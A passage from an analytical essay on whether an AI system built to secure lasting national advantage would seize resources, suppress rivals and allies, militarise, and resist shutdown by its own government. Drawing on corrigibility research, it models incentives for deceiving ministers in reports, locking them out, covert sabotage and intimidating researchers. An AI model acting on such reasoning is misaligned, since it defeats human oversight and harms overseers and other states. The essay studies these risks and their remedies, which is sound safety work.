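States have long lived with imperfect security. For their argument, Katzke and Futerman adopt defensive realism, the view that states put survival first and act mainly to prevent threats to it, without seeking expansion or dominance. They also describe a Chinese strategic concept, "asymmetric strategic stability", that relies on the powers remaining vulnerable to one another. Mateusz observes that the United States did not launch a nuclear attack on Moscow in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was catching up, or a first strike on Pyongyang in the early 2000s. If officials who say "lasting advantage" mean roughly what governments have pursued in the past, a system that acted on that meaning would stop well short of maximising advantage.

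Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives some reason to think AI systems could understand orders in this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gave everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the same aim and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused, on the grounds that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering. This was a single informal exchange, and a system with real laboratories might not act as the model answered. The case was also easy, and it is much harder to judge whether a twelfth intrusion into B's networks goes beyond what A's government had in mind.

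A system might understand what the government had in mind and still not care. A system that aimed to do what the government would want would adopt its tolerance of risk along with its aims, but one that valued advantage for its own sake would do so only if training had made that tolerance part of its goal. This could happen if, for example, the system learned what advantage was from the decisions of governments that had settled for less than complete safety. The wording of the mandate would not show whether this had happened.

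States also have reasons for restraint that such a system might lack. They fear retaliation, which would matter less to a system that could prevent it. They also want many other things, and Thorstad points out that agents with several goals are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of the others. A government may decide against a fifth submarine because it wants the money for hospitals. If lasting advantage over B were the system's only final goal, it would have no competing use for the money and would keep spending unless its designers had given it some other reason to stop.

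## Why it would gather resources and suppress competitors

State A's system can use its resources to strengthen A or to weaken B, and by premise 3 both serve its goal. For most final goals, such as the chess robot's, resources are only a means. But national advantage consists partly of power, so gaining resources for A is almost by definition progress toward the goal. A system that doubles A's computing power has already achieved part of its goal, even if nobody ever uses the new machines against B.

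However, the definition covers only what A holds, so a chip that schedules operations in one of A's hospitals counts towards A's strength as much as a chip in the system's own data centre. The system has a reason to take the hospital's chip only if it expects to do more for A's lead with it than the hospital does. This is an ordinary instrumental reason, and a weaker one, because a country that deprived its hospitals and factories of computing power would soon fall behind in other ways. A very capable system might still judge that most of A's resources would do more for the lead under its own control.

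### What it would gather

Most of the resources that would help A also give the system some means of hindering B.

| Resource | What it adds to A's strength | What it allows against B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More copies of the system and larger training runs | B cannot buy the chips that A has bought |
| Energy | Power for data centres and factories | A can outbid B for fuel and equipment |
| Money | Staff, machinery and research | A can hire away B's engineers and suppliers |
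| Data | Better forecasts and designs | Knowledge of B's plans and weak points |
| Access to networks | Faster coordination between A's agencies | Spying and sabotage |
| Military systems | Defence of A's territory and data centres | Threats, blockades and attacks |
| Political support | Budgets, permits and exemptions from oversight | Sanctions, export controls and help from allies |

The system can also use one resource to get another. It can buy chips with money, run more copies of itself on those chips, and use the copies to earn money or find ways into networks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI chips as a currency of power.

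Political support matters most to a system that cannot take what it needs. The novelist Stanisław Lem described how such a system might gain resources in *The Investigation* (1959), in a passage reproduced by Turchin and Denkenberger. A character predicts that both superpowers will hand military planning to ever larger computers. Each computer first demands its own enlargement. It might also decide that its country needs more of a certain steel and request loans to pay for it. The other side may take the lead while parliament debates the loans, so parliament eventually loses its say. The computers don't need to steal, because their owners hand over each resource for fear of the rival. State A's system seems likelier to gain resources this way than by theft, at least at first.

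### Building up or wearing down

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, named both methods in August 2026 when he called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. Economists who study conflict can compare the two methods using a standard formula called the contest function. It gives A's chance of prevailing as p = x/(x + y), where x is A's strength and y is B's, as in a raffle where each unit of strength is a ticket. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to model people who spend money to win a political favour, and Jack Hirshleifer applied it to conflict more broadly.

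| A's strength and B's | A's chance now | With ten more units for A | With ten fewer for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.444 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.667 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.889 |

If adding a unit of strength takes the same resources as removing one from a rival, the side that is behind gains more by building, while the leader gains more by weakening its rival. Ten units are a quarter of B's strength when B has 40, but only a sixth of A's when A has 60. When A has x units and B has y, a small reduction in B's strength is worth x/y times as much to A as an equal increase in its own, which is 1.5 times at 60 to 40 and four times at 80 to 20. On this model, A's system would shift its effort from building to suppression as its lead grew, though A's ministers might expect it to reduce its efforts.

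That result depends on using a formula based on the ratio of the two strengths. Hirshleifer also examined a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between them. If A has a strength of 60 and B has 40, adding ten to A or taking ten from B widens the gap from 20 to 30, so A has no reason to prefer one over the other. Nobody has established which version fits a rivalry over AI. In both versions, weakening B helps A, whoever is ahead.

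The basic model leaves out retaliation, gains from trade and unequal costs, though unequal costs are easy to add. A would need to build 20 more units to raise its chance from 0.60 to 0.667. Destroying ten of B's units would have the same effect, so it is the better option if it costs less than building 20.

A can gain from attacking B even if B retaliates equally. If B loses ten units and destroys ten of A's in return, the strengths become 50 and 30, and A's chance is 0.625, still higher than before the exchange. A is worse off only if it loses more than 15 units. The system would also reject some trades that benefit both sides. A deal that adds ten units to each side lowers A's chance from 0.60 to 0.583, so the system would accept a deal only if A gained at least one and a half times as much as B.

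A government would usually see the exchange of attacks as a disaster and the trade deal as a success. A system that valued only national advantage would judge both by relative strength alone, much as in the formula.

### Who counts as a competitor

The mandate names state B, but B's strength depends on its laboratories, AI systems and power companies, and on the foreign firms that sell it machinery. Weakening any of these would weaken B, so the system could come to treat a machinery maker in a neutral country as part of the rivalry, even though the ministry never mentioned it.

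Allies pose a different problem because they can change sides. Suppose that 15 of A's 60 units belong to an ally, C. If C defects, A's camp has 45 units to B's 55, and A's chance falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The system would therefore have good reason to keep C dependent on A for chips or software. It might even weaken C deliberately. If C lost its 15 units and B didn't gain them, A's chance would be 0.53, so the system would prefer that to leaving C intact if it thought C was more than about 47% likely to defect.

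C might have its own reasons to leave. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that even allies would be gravely concerned if a state let AI systems design their own successors with minimal human oversight, since an AI that escaped control would threaten them too. So if A's system grew quickly to guard against C's defection, it could cause C to defect.

Within A, the candidates for suppression include an agency that holds chips the system could use, a company that publishes models B can download, and a legislator who wants to cut the budget. None is a rival of A, but the system would calculate that each reduces A's lead. Turchin and Denkenberger list other AI developers as a separate class of enemy and think that stopping them would probably be more urgent than disarming states, because a second advanced AI would be harder to fight. The methods they imagine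 include erasing hard drives, inserting errors into code and making late-night calls to intimidate researchers. The system would also have reason to stop its creators from starting another copy with different goals.

To support the claim of urgency, Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times over one year, the typical gap between the first and the second would be around eight hours. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence, so the real gap could be far longer. Their final category is enemies that do not exist yet, so the AI would still have potential enemies however successful it was.

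The system might also treat its own successor as a competitor. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including any it created by improving itself. State A's system would care more about its successor's goal than about its own survival. It could welcome a stronger replacement if it could verify that the replacement would pursue A's advantage, but otherwise it would see an upgrade ordered by the ministry as a threat.

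More careful wording would narrow both the category of competitors and the methods allowed against them. A ministry could write: "Improve A's position relative to B's armed forces and state laboratories by adding to A's own capacity. Take no action against any person or organisation in A, in an allied country or in a neutral one. Only the joint staff may add to the list of competitors." The system could still buy up chips that a neutral country needs, since buying adds to A's capacity. And the wording binds only a system that aims to follow instructions. A system that aimed at A's advantage for its own sake would have a reason to persuade the joint staff to lengthen the list.

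### Militarisation as a convergent goal

Turchin and Denkenberger expect any AI with unbounded goals to arm itself against rivals. They define militarisation as creating the means to kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, together with the strategic postures needed to win a contest for global dominance. This definition is broad enough to include a disinformation campaign.

Turchin and Denkenberger extend the argument to systems that do not maximise anything. Such a system can either lose to more single-minded rivals and disappear, or temporarily adopt the goal of defeating them, much as civilians put on uniforms in wartime. The temporary goal may last, because there could always be another enemy to prepare for. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the Soviet Union, which put enormous resources into its armed forces at the expense of the workers whose welfare was supposed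 to be its purpose.

State A's system would start further along this path because its goal already concerns a rival. It would also have its owners' help. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that cooperates with its creators, unlike one trying to escape them, can improve itself without having to fight them and can ask people for help when it gets stuck. They therefore expect military projects to advance fastest. While the rivalry lasted, such a system could gather many resources without deceiving anyone about what it was gathering.

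Their dilemma is too stark, because weak states have survived for centuries beside strong ones through alliances, deterrence and trade, and an AI might do the same. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which rational agents trade and cooperate for as long as that yields more than taking resources by force. An AI that wanted paperclips would therefore accept a deal that gave both sides more steel, but one that wanted a lasting advantage over B would accept only a deal that gave A more than B, which B would have little reason to offer. So the argument that an AI would militarise is stronger for state A's system than for the typical AI system Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind.

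### What B would do about it

The main objection is that a system that grabbed resources and attacked competitors would provoke sabotage or war, and so leave A worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues give the best-known account of how this would happen, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into an unassailable position, and that the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. The responses they describe escalate from espionage and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

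Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is well within states' abilities. The largest AI projects need data centres so big and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The contest function shows roughly how this threat changes the incentive. Suppose A's system openly destroys ten of B's 40 units, and B may reply by destroying half of A's 60. A reply would leave both sides with 30 units and reduce A's chance to 0.50, so the attack is worth making only if the probability of a reply is below 40%. Now suppose the system covertly destroys five units instead, with a 10% risk of exposure and the same reply if B finds out. A's chance averages about 0.615, slightly better than the 0.60 it had by doing nothing, so a threat that deters the open attack can still leave the covert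 one worthwhile.

Secrecy might protect A less than these figures suggest. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether MAIM could match nuclear deterrence. One objection is that states could not reliably tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing, because B would sabotage A's project for looking threatening, whether or not A had attacked anyone. If that is right, A's system would have to hide its growth as well as its attacks, and large data centres are hard to hide. It would also have to protect them, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as an escalation. The same defences might make the system harder for A's own government to switch off.

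Other critics doubt that sabotage would achieve much. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers whose training run had been corrupted could return to the last sound version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the small sample of tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

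If sabotage only delays a programme, B's threat deters A's system less, but the system also gains less by sabotaging B. It would have to keep attacking, and each attack would carry a new risk of discovery. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND add that a state that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. A threatened state might therefore press on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can still steer a determined rival away from its riskiest projects and force it to spend on protection.

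The threat could also push A's system towards violence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China is racing to superintelligence. If each side expects the other to attack on such evidence, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, which could lead A's system to act sooner.

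B may not be so ready to attack. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach general AI first, steal what it can of their research and then put the technology to better use. A's system could then grow with little interference, though B's spies would keep reducing A's lead. Mueller also notes that some attacks on AI targets would take few resources, and that such attacks can be worth trying even when they will probably fail. This reasoning applies to A's system as much as to B, and favours many small operations over a few large ones.

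On balance, the incentive to suppress competitors survives the objection. Conspicuous suppression becomes unattractive, so the system would have more reason to use covert, gradual or deniable methods, such as outbidding B for parts or introducing flaws that look like ordinary bugs. The objection could be stronger if both states adopted arrangements that made even quiet suppression less worthwhile. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, meaning that a country's AI industry could absorb an attack and carry on. If B had spare data centres and could restore its models within days, A's system would gain little by damaging them and would do better to build capacity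 of its own. Simulated crises with language models offer some evidence on whether a given system would weigh these consequences sensibly.

### What even superintelligence might not overcome

So far B's strength has been a number that A's system can reduce with enough effort. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that this holds for a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, so on population alone the contest function would give the United States a 93% chance of prevailing, yet North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size and strength. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so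 the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

To escape from this, A's system would need either a first strike that destroyed all of B's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence would probably achieve neither, because B has so many cheap countermeasures:

- it can disconnect its command systems from outside networks;
- it can choose routes and timings by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict without information it has no way of getting;
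- it can multiply decoys until sorting them from real weapons becomes computationally intractable;
- it can smuggle small nuclear devices into A in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs;
- it can move its missile submarines into a large lake if the oceans become transparent to A's sensors.

A first strike would also have to work the first time, without a realistic test. If it involved 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that every step succeeded would be 37%. Fearon expects AI to face similar problems outside war, because even a brilliant weapon design has to be funded and manufactured, and depends on thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

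His one large exception is an AI that could brainwash or extort B's leaders. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that, although he finds near-universal mind control fanciful. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right. His subject is what a state could do with such a system, and he assumes the state would weigh the risk to its own cities. A system that valued only A's advantage would also weigh that risk, but because losing cities would weaken A, not because people would die.

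Fearon's argument makes conquering a nuclear-armed B a poor plan for almost any system able to follow it, but it does not apply to the rest of the rivalry. He accepts that AI could improve targeting and cyberattacks enough to decide fights over marginal territory, and B's nuclear weapons would not stop A from buying up chips, drawing away B's allies or slowing its laboratories. B's leaders may also not share his confidence, and as Rendall and colleagues observe, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. A prudent system would therefore keep well away from B's nuclear forces, and might try to convince B that it was doing so.

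## Why it might resist shutdown by its own government

Part of Premise 3 is that continued operation serves the system's goal. This is hardly controversial when B is the one trying to disable the system, since a disabled system can no longer help A. It is less obvious why the system would resist shutdown by A's own government, which built it to help the country.

### Serving the country against its government

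A country's interests can differ from what its government wants. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop Charles de Gaulle's government from negotiating Algerian independence, and they claimed to be acting for France. A system whose final goal is A's advantage, rather than doing what A's government asks or would want, could face a similar choice whenever it expected an order to reduce A's lead.

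Ministers might, for example, halt the system for a safety review. Suppose their country, A, has 120 units of computing power and its rival, B, has 100. B adds four units a month, and A adds none while its system is off. After six months B leads by 124 to 120. The ministers may accept this to find out whether the system is safe, but under the system's goal, safety matters only where an accident would set A back.

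An election might also bring in a government that moves the system to medical research or signs a treaty limiting both countries' data centres, so the system would have a stake in who won. An agent has reason to guard its goals against change, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that this holds even after the agent learns that its programmers had meant to give it the new goal all along. Ministers therefore could not overcome its resistance by explaining that they had never wanted it to pursue advantage whatever the consequences.

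The stop order might also be a forgery by B, which could use it to disable A's system without attacking it. Even a perfectly obedient system should therefore check where its orders come from. But a system whose goals gave it a reason to keep running could abuse this check by treating every order that conflicted with those goals as a possible forgery.

The system could resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" assumes that nobody else will fetch it. A system that expected its replacement to pursue A's advantage would let the ministers switch it off.

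### The stop order as a decision

Suppose the system estimates that A has a 0.30 chance of keeping its lead if the system obeys a stop order. If it resists and succeeds, the chance is 0.80. If it resists and fails, the chance is 0.20, because A has lost time in the struggle and its ministers will not trust another AI system for years. If q is the probability that resistance works, resisting gives A a chance of

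0.80q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.60q.

Resisting has a higher expected value than obeying (0.30) once q, the chance that resistance succeeds, exceeds 1/6, so the system would resist even if it expected to fail four times out of five. The threshold is low because failure leaves the system only 0.10 worse off than obeying, while success leaves it 0.50 better off.

Designers could try to raise the threshold by making the system averse to disobedience. Suppose it assigns a penalty c to resisting, in the same units as the chances above, whether or not the attempt works. Resisting is then worthwhile to the system only if q exceeds (0.10 + c)/0.60.

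| Cost of disobedience, c | Resistance pays if its chance of working exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 0.1 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 0.2 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 0.3 | 2/3 (67%) |
| 0.4 | 5/6 (83%) |
| 0.5 or more | never |

A weak system will obey even if it has no aversion to resisting. If A's engineers can cut its power within a minute, it may put its chance of resisting successfully at 5%, well below 1/6. Its obedience then shows only that it expected to lose. If the same system later puts q at 0.9, resisting gives A a chance of 0.74, and only an aversion of at least 0.44 would stop it. Ministers who had seen it obey ten stop orders while it was weak would have learned almost nothing about its aversion, c.

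Several things could make q high. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also quote Lukas Gloor's idea that it might send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. State A's system would have little use for that, since arming another state could end A's lead. But it might need less human help than the French generals did. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because conscripts heard de Gaulle's appeal on the radio and refused to follow them, a risk that a system relying on its own copies would not face.

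The decision also depends on how well A could do without the system. If a rebuilt version were nearly ready and A had a 0.70 chance of keeping its lead after a shutdown, resisting would make sense only if the chance of success were above 5/6, even for a system with no aversion to resisting. A system therefore has the strongest reason to resist when its government's whole lead depends on it.

A system can also act before any shutdown order arrives. Suppose it would obey an order, and there is a 20% chance of one this year. A's chance of keeping its lead then averages 0.70. By leaving alarming results out of its reports, the system might halve the risk of an order and raise the average to 0.75. Even if the deception made its work less effective, lowering A's chance without an order from 0.80 to 0.75, the average would still be higher, at 0.705. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that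 if an agent assigns too little utility to shutting down compared with continuing, it will accept some loss to make its programmers less likely to press the shutdown button.

### Giving credit for stopping

One remedy is to adjust the credit. In the model used by Soares and colleagues, the agent pursues its normal goal unless someone presses the button, after which it gets a fixed credit for shutting down. A credit of 0.30 would make A's system try to avoid the order. A credit of 0.90 would make it seek the order, and if it could not reach the switch, it might do something harmful to frighten the ministers into using it. That would be a serious fault in a system with access to weapons. At 0.80, the system has no incentive to cause or prevent the order.

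The credit needed to keep the system indifferent to shutdown changes with A's prospects, and Stuart Armstrong has proposed a correcting term that would adjust for this automatically. But indifference alone does not make a system corrigible as Soares et al. define the term. The system must also repair its off-switch if it breaks, or at least report the fault, and any systems it builds must be corrigible too. If B's hackers disabled the switch, a system that was only indifferent would have no reason to report it. The paper concludes that no proposal had yet met all its conditions.

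The paper's warning about penalties applies directly to c, the penalty for refusing a lawful order. If an agent has an incentive to mislead its programmers and is penalized for deception, it has reason to search for ways of misleading them that do not count as deception. The paper compares adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A's system, if penalized for refusing a lawful order, might persuade a friendly legislator to delay the vote that would make the order lawful. Its designers would have done better to build a system that never looked for ways around the penalty.

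*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, proposes giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. If the AI gained access to its own off-button, it would press it, so an escape from human control would end in shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson think the danger of such an AI manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than it looks. A defence ministry would also object that a rival state could disable the system by giving it access to that button.

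### Not knowing what the government wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that would have an incentive to keep its off-switch working. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to stop it. It aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose A's system is considering an operation that would cripple B's chip industry. The operation is worth +10 if A's government wants this, but −20 if the government cares more about an alliance that the operation would destroy. The table compares acting at once with waiting for the government to decide, both for a government that always chooses correctly and for one that chooses wrongly 5% of the time.

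| System's confidence that the government wants the operation | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, no errors | Value of waiting, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

If the system is 70% confident that an operation would help, waiting for approval is much better, because the government can veto the operation if it would do harm. Even at 99% confidence, waiting is slightly better if the government never errs. But if the government errs 5% of the time, a system more than about 97% confident would do better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. A very capable system might come to see ministers as similarly unfit to have an off-switch.

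If a system is certain that its goal is country A's advantage, it learns nothing new about that goal from a stop order by A's government. The order shows that ministers want something else, but the system's goal is not to do what they want. It therefore lacks one reason to obey that a system unsure of its goal would have, which is that the order could help it work out what its goal is.

The system could still learn facts from an order. According to the paper, even a robot that knew a person's wishes perfectly might lack some information that the person had. If ministers stopped the operation because a spy had warned that B would respond with a blockade, the system should stop too, since a blockade would hurt A. But this reason to obey weakens as the system becomes better informed than the ministers. If they stopped the operation because they had changed their minds about the rivalry, the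 system would have no such fact to learn.

The model also helps analyze forged orders. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors distinguish a person pressing the switch from lightning triggering it, which reveals nothing about what anyone wants. A forged order is worse than lightning because B would send it just when stopping would hurt A most. Suppose that in any month there is a 1% chance of a genuine stop order and a 0.5% chance of a forged one. Any order that arrives would then have a one-in-three chance of being forged. If the ministry confirms genuine orders through a second channel, and B can forge that confirmation only one time in 20, the chance that a confirmed order is forged falls to about 2%. The ministry could also have the first order pause the system for an hour while officials confirm it, so that obeying a forgery would usually do little harm.

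The more uncertain the robot is about what the person wants, the less useful it becomes. This loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, and a system directing a rivalry between states would have many. In the model, the robot can also learn what the person wants only from her decision. A system that could read the ministers' private messages might instead disable its switch first, find out what they wanted, and then decide whether to proceed.

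Soares and his co-authors had already warned that uncertainty would not help if the designers gave the agent the wrong way of resolving it. They imagined an agent that had to maximise people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produced it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Similarly, a system that learned from decades of strategy papers what A "really" wanted might treat a president's order to stop as an aberration. The philosopher Sven Neth also challenges the off-switch result in *Off-switching not guaranteed*.

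### Patience and the price of staying on

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses three theorems to extend the argument beyond agents that maximise expected utility. The first shows that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, provided the agent meets six conditions, mostly ordinary ones about consistency and planning ahead. If it instead prefers the button pressed, it will try to get it pressed.

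An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such agents are hard to make useful. Suppose an agent discovers facts and always prefers the outcome with more facts when two outcomes have the same running time. It may find zero to five facts before either an early or a late shutdown, which gives 36 pairs of one early and one late outcome. If the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of them. For example, if it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two with a late one, it must prefer three with a late shutdown to three with an early one.

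The third theorem is about patience. An agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will give up more.

State A's system has to give weight to later years because its goal is a lasting lead. Suppose that keeping the system running adds one unit a year to the value of that lead, starting next year. If each year counts for 5% less than the one before, the system would give up as many as 19 units now to avoid a permanent shutdown. If each year counts for half as much as the one before, it would give up at most one. The second system would be much easier to stop, but it would not be much use for securing a lasting lead.

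Thornley doubts that training an aversion to tampering with the button would solve the problem, for two reasons that correspond to weaknesses in c. First, the aversion might be too narrow. A system punished for blocking access to its button might still build a decoy button, threaten people or get another agent to block access, so c would be zero for any method its trainers had not thought of. Second, the aversion might be too weak, so that a large enough opportunity outweighed it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a standard that would address this second problem. Once someone orders a shutdown, blocking it must always be worse than some other option. The "non-Archimedean utilities" in the title are scales on which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so on such a scale no gain in national advantage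 could justify blocking a shutdown order.

Thornley has also explored agents that have preferences between two outcomes only if they would run for the same time in both. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way in small grid games. The agents collected coins efficiently but chose at random between longer and shorter games. A's government might like a system that worked hard for A while it ran and would give up nothing to run longer. But such a system would presumably also give up nothing to keep running when B was trying to shut it down, so A would have to defend it by other means.

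Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this method can make agents perform worse. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five. A standard agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid, while an agent trained to be neutral about the game's length often settles for the shorter game. The loss has no upper limit, because any number of coins could be available only in the longer game.

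### Whether a request changes the agent's mind

Thorstad's main reply to Thornley concerns one condition of the first theorem, that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference before the request is therefore a poor guide to what it will do afterwards. A request to shut down could likewise change an AI system's choice, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous and because an agent that respects people's wishes will prefer to comply.

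The first of these points holds for state A's system in some cases. If ministers order it to stop because its next step could start a nuclear war, it should take the warning seriously, since a devastated A would have little advantage left. An order to stop because ministers have signed a treaty contains no such warning. Thorstad also addresses a narrower question, whether AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. A system that evaded an arms treaty for a year could do great harm that fell far short of that.

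The point about respect for people's wishes is stronger. A system that valued obedience as well as national advantage would have a positive c, perhaps a large one. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects resistance must defend the assumption that the system cares little about what people want. Premise 1 includes that assumption, because under it the system's final goal is national advantage, with nothing to balance it. His reply is therefore mainly an objection to premise 1. If the premise is true in that strict form, the system still has a reason to resist.

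### Hardened against the enemy

A state that expects sabotage has reason to build a system that is hard to stop. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack an American superintelligence project with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, while hoping to keep the war limited. To help the system survive such attacks, the state's engineers might keep copies of it at several sites, give it independent power supplies and software that repairs itself, and design it to work for weeks without contact with headquarters.

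A's own officials would probably find the system harder to stop as well, though this is an inference from how such defences work and nobody appears to have tested it. If A keeps copies at six sites and officials have an independent 95% chance of shutting down each one, they have a 74% chance of shutting down all six. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes between an AI system's decision to obey and whether the system and any subagents have actually shut down. The copy at headquarters might comply while a copy that never received the order keeps running.

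A system's purpose can bring it into conflict with its own government over shutdown. The Soviet "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, was meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership. A system built for that purpose cannot stand down just because the leadership is silent.

Training could make resistance more likely. A ministry might rehearse thousands of attacks in which B cuts the power, jams communications or sends false instructions, and reward the system for staying in operation. A shutdown by its owner could look to the system much like one of these attacks. Unless the ministry also rehearsed genuine stop orders and rewarded the system for obeying them, the system would have been trained only to keep running.

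However, hardening a system against B need not make it harder for A to stop. A could hold secret codes for hardware that cuts the power without relying on the system's software. This would work best if the system could neither alter the hardware nor influence the people who held the codes. Those people would also become obvious targets for B.

### Which part of the government

Different parts of A's government may give the system conflicting orders. Suppose the president orders it to continue, the legislature has cut off its funding, a court has ordered a pause, and the commander on site believes the court has no jurisdiction. A system whose only goal was to obey would have to settle a constitutional dispute to know which order to follow. If its goal was instead to secure A's advantage, it could follow whichever order served that goal and claim, perhaps correctly, to be obeying lawful authority.

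The formal work gives little guidance. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, acknowledges that this is false, and sets aside the resulting questions. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors include only one person in their game and leave adding a second for future work.

A state could decide in advance how many authorities must agree before the system has to stop. Suppose each of the four authorities has a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency and ordering a stop, and a 1% chance each year of ordering one wrongly, through error or because B has deceived it. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

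| Orders needed to stop the system | Chance of stopping it in an emergency | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 3.9% |
| Any two | 91.6% | 0.06% |
| All four | 24.0% | almost none |

Requiring two orders seems a sensible compromise, although a ministry that feared B more than its own system might require more. The figures would be worse if the authorities did not judge independently. All four might rely on reports the system had written, and one misleading report could then keep them all from acting. A higher requirement also makes shutdown easier for the system to prevent, because it has to dissuade all four authorities if one order is enough, but only one of them if all four must agree.

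Elections raise a similar problem. Thornley notes that a system may align with what people want now and keep pursuing it after they change their minds. He sees this as another reason for a shutdown button, since people could then replace the system with one that served their new wishes. But an outgoing president who agreed with the system's old aim might be unwilling to press the button, and the winner of a disputed election might have no recognised authority to do so.

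### Striking first

Even if the government and the system would both rather keep working together, each might act against the other out of fear. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma, citing Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* among other works. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects people may try to shut it down, and each may benefit from striking first.

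In the earlier example, A has a 0.80 chance of keeping its lead if the system and the government cooperate, and 0.30 if the government shuts the system down. Suppose the chance is 0.70 if the system locks the ministers out before they act. A lockout then gives A better odds if the system estimates that a shutdown is more than 20% likely. The ministers might value continued cooperation at 100, shutting the system down at 60 and being locked out at zero. They do better to shut it down if they think a lockout is more than 40% likely. Now suppose the system finds a contingency plan for a shutdown and raises its estimate from 10% to 25%. This gives it a reason to lock the ministers out, and if they realise this, they have a reason to shut it down sooner.

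This result depends heavily on the 0.70 figure. A system that fought its own government would damage the country it was trying to help, and B could exploit the confusion. If a lockout left A with only a 0.45 chance, the system would wait unless it thought a shutdown was more than 70% likely. Its concern for A therefore gives it a reason for restraint that a machine with an unrelated goal might lack. Thorstad's reply also applies here, because a system that respected the ministers' wishes would take the contingency plan as evidence of what worried them and might try to address those worries.

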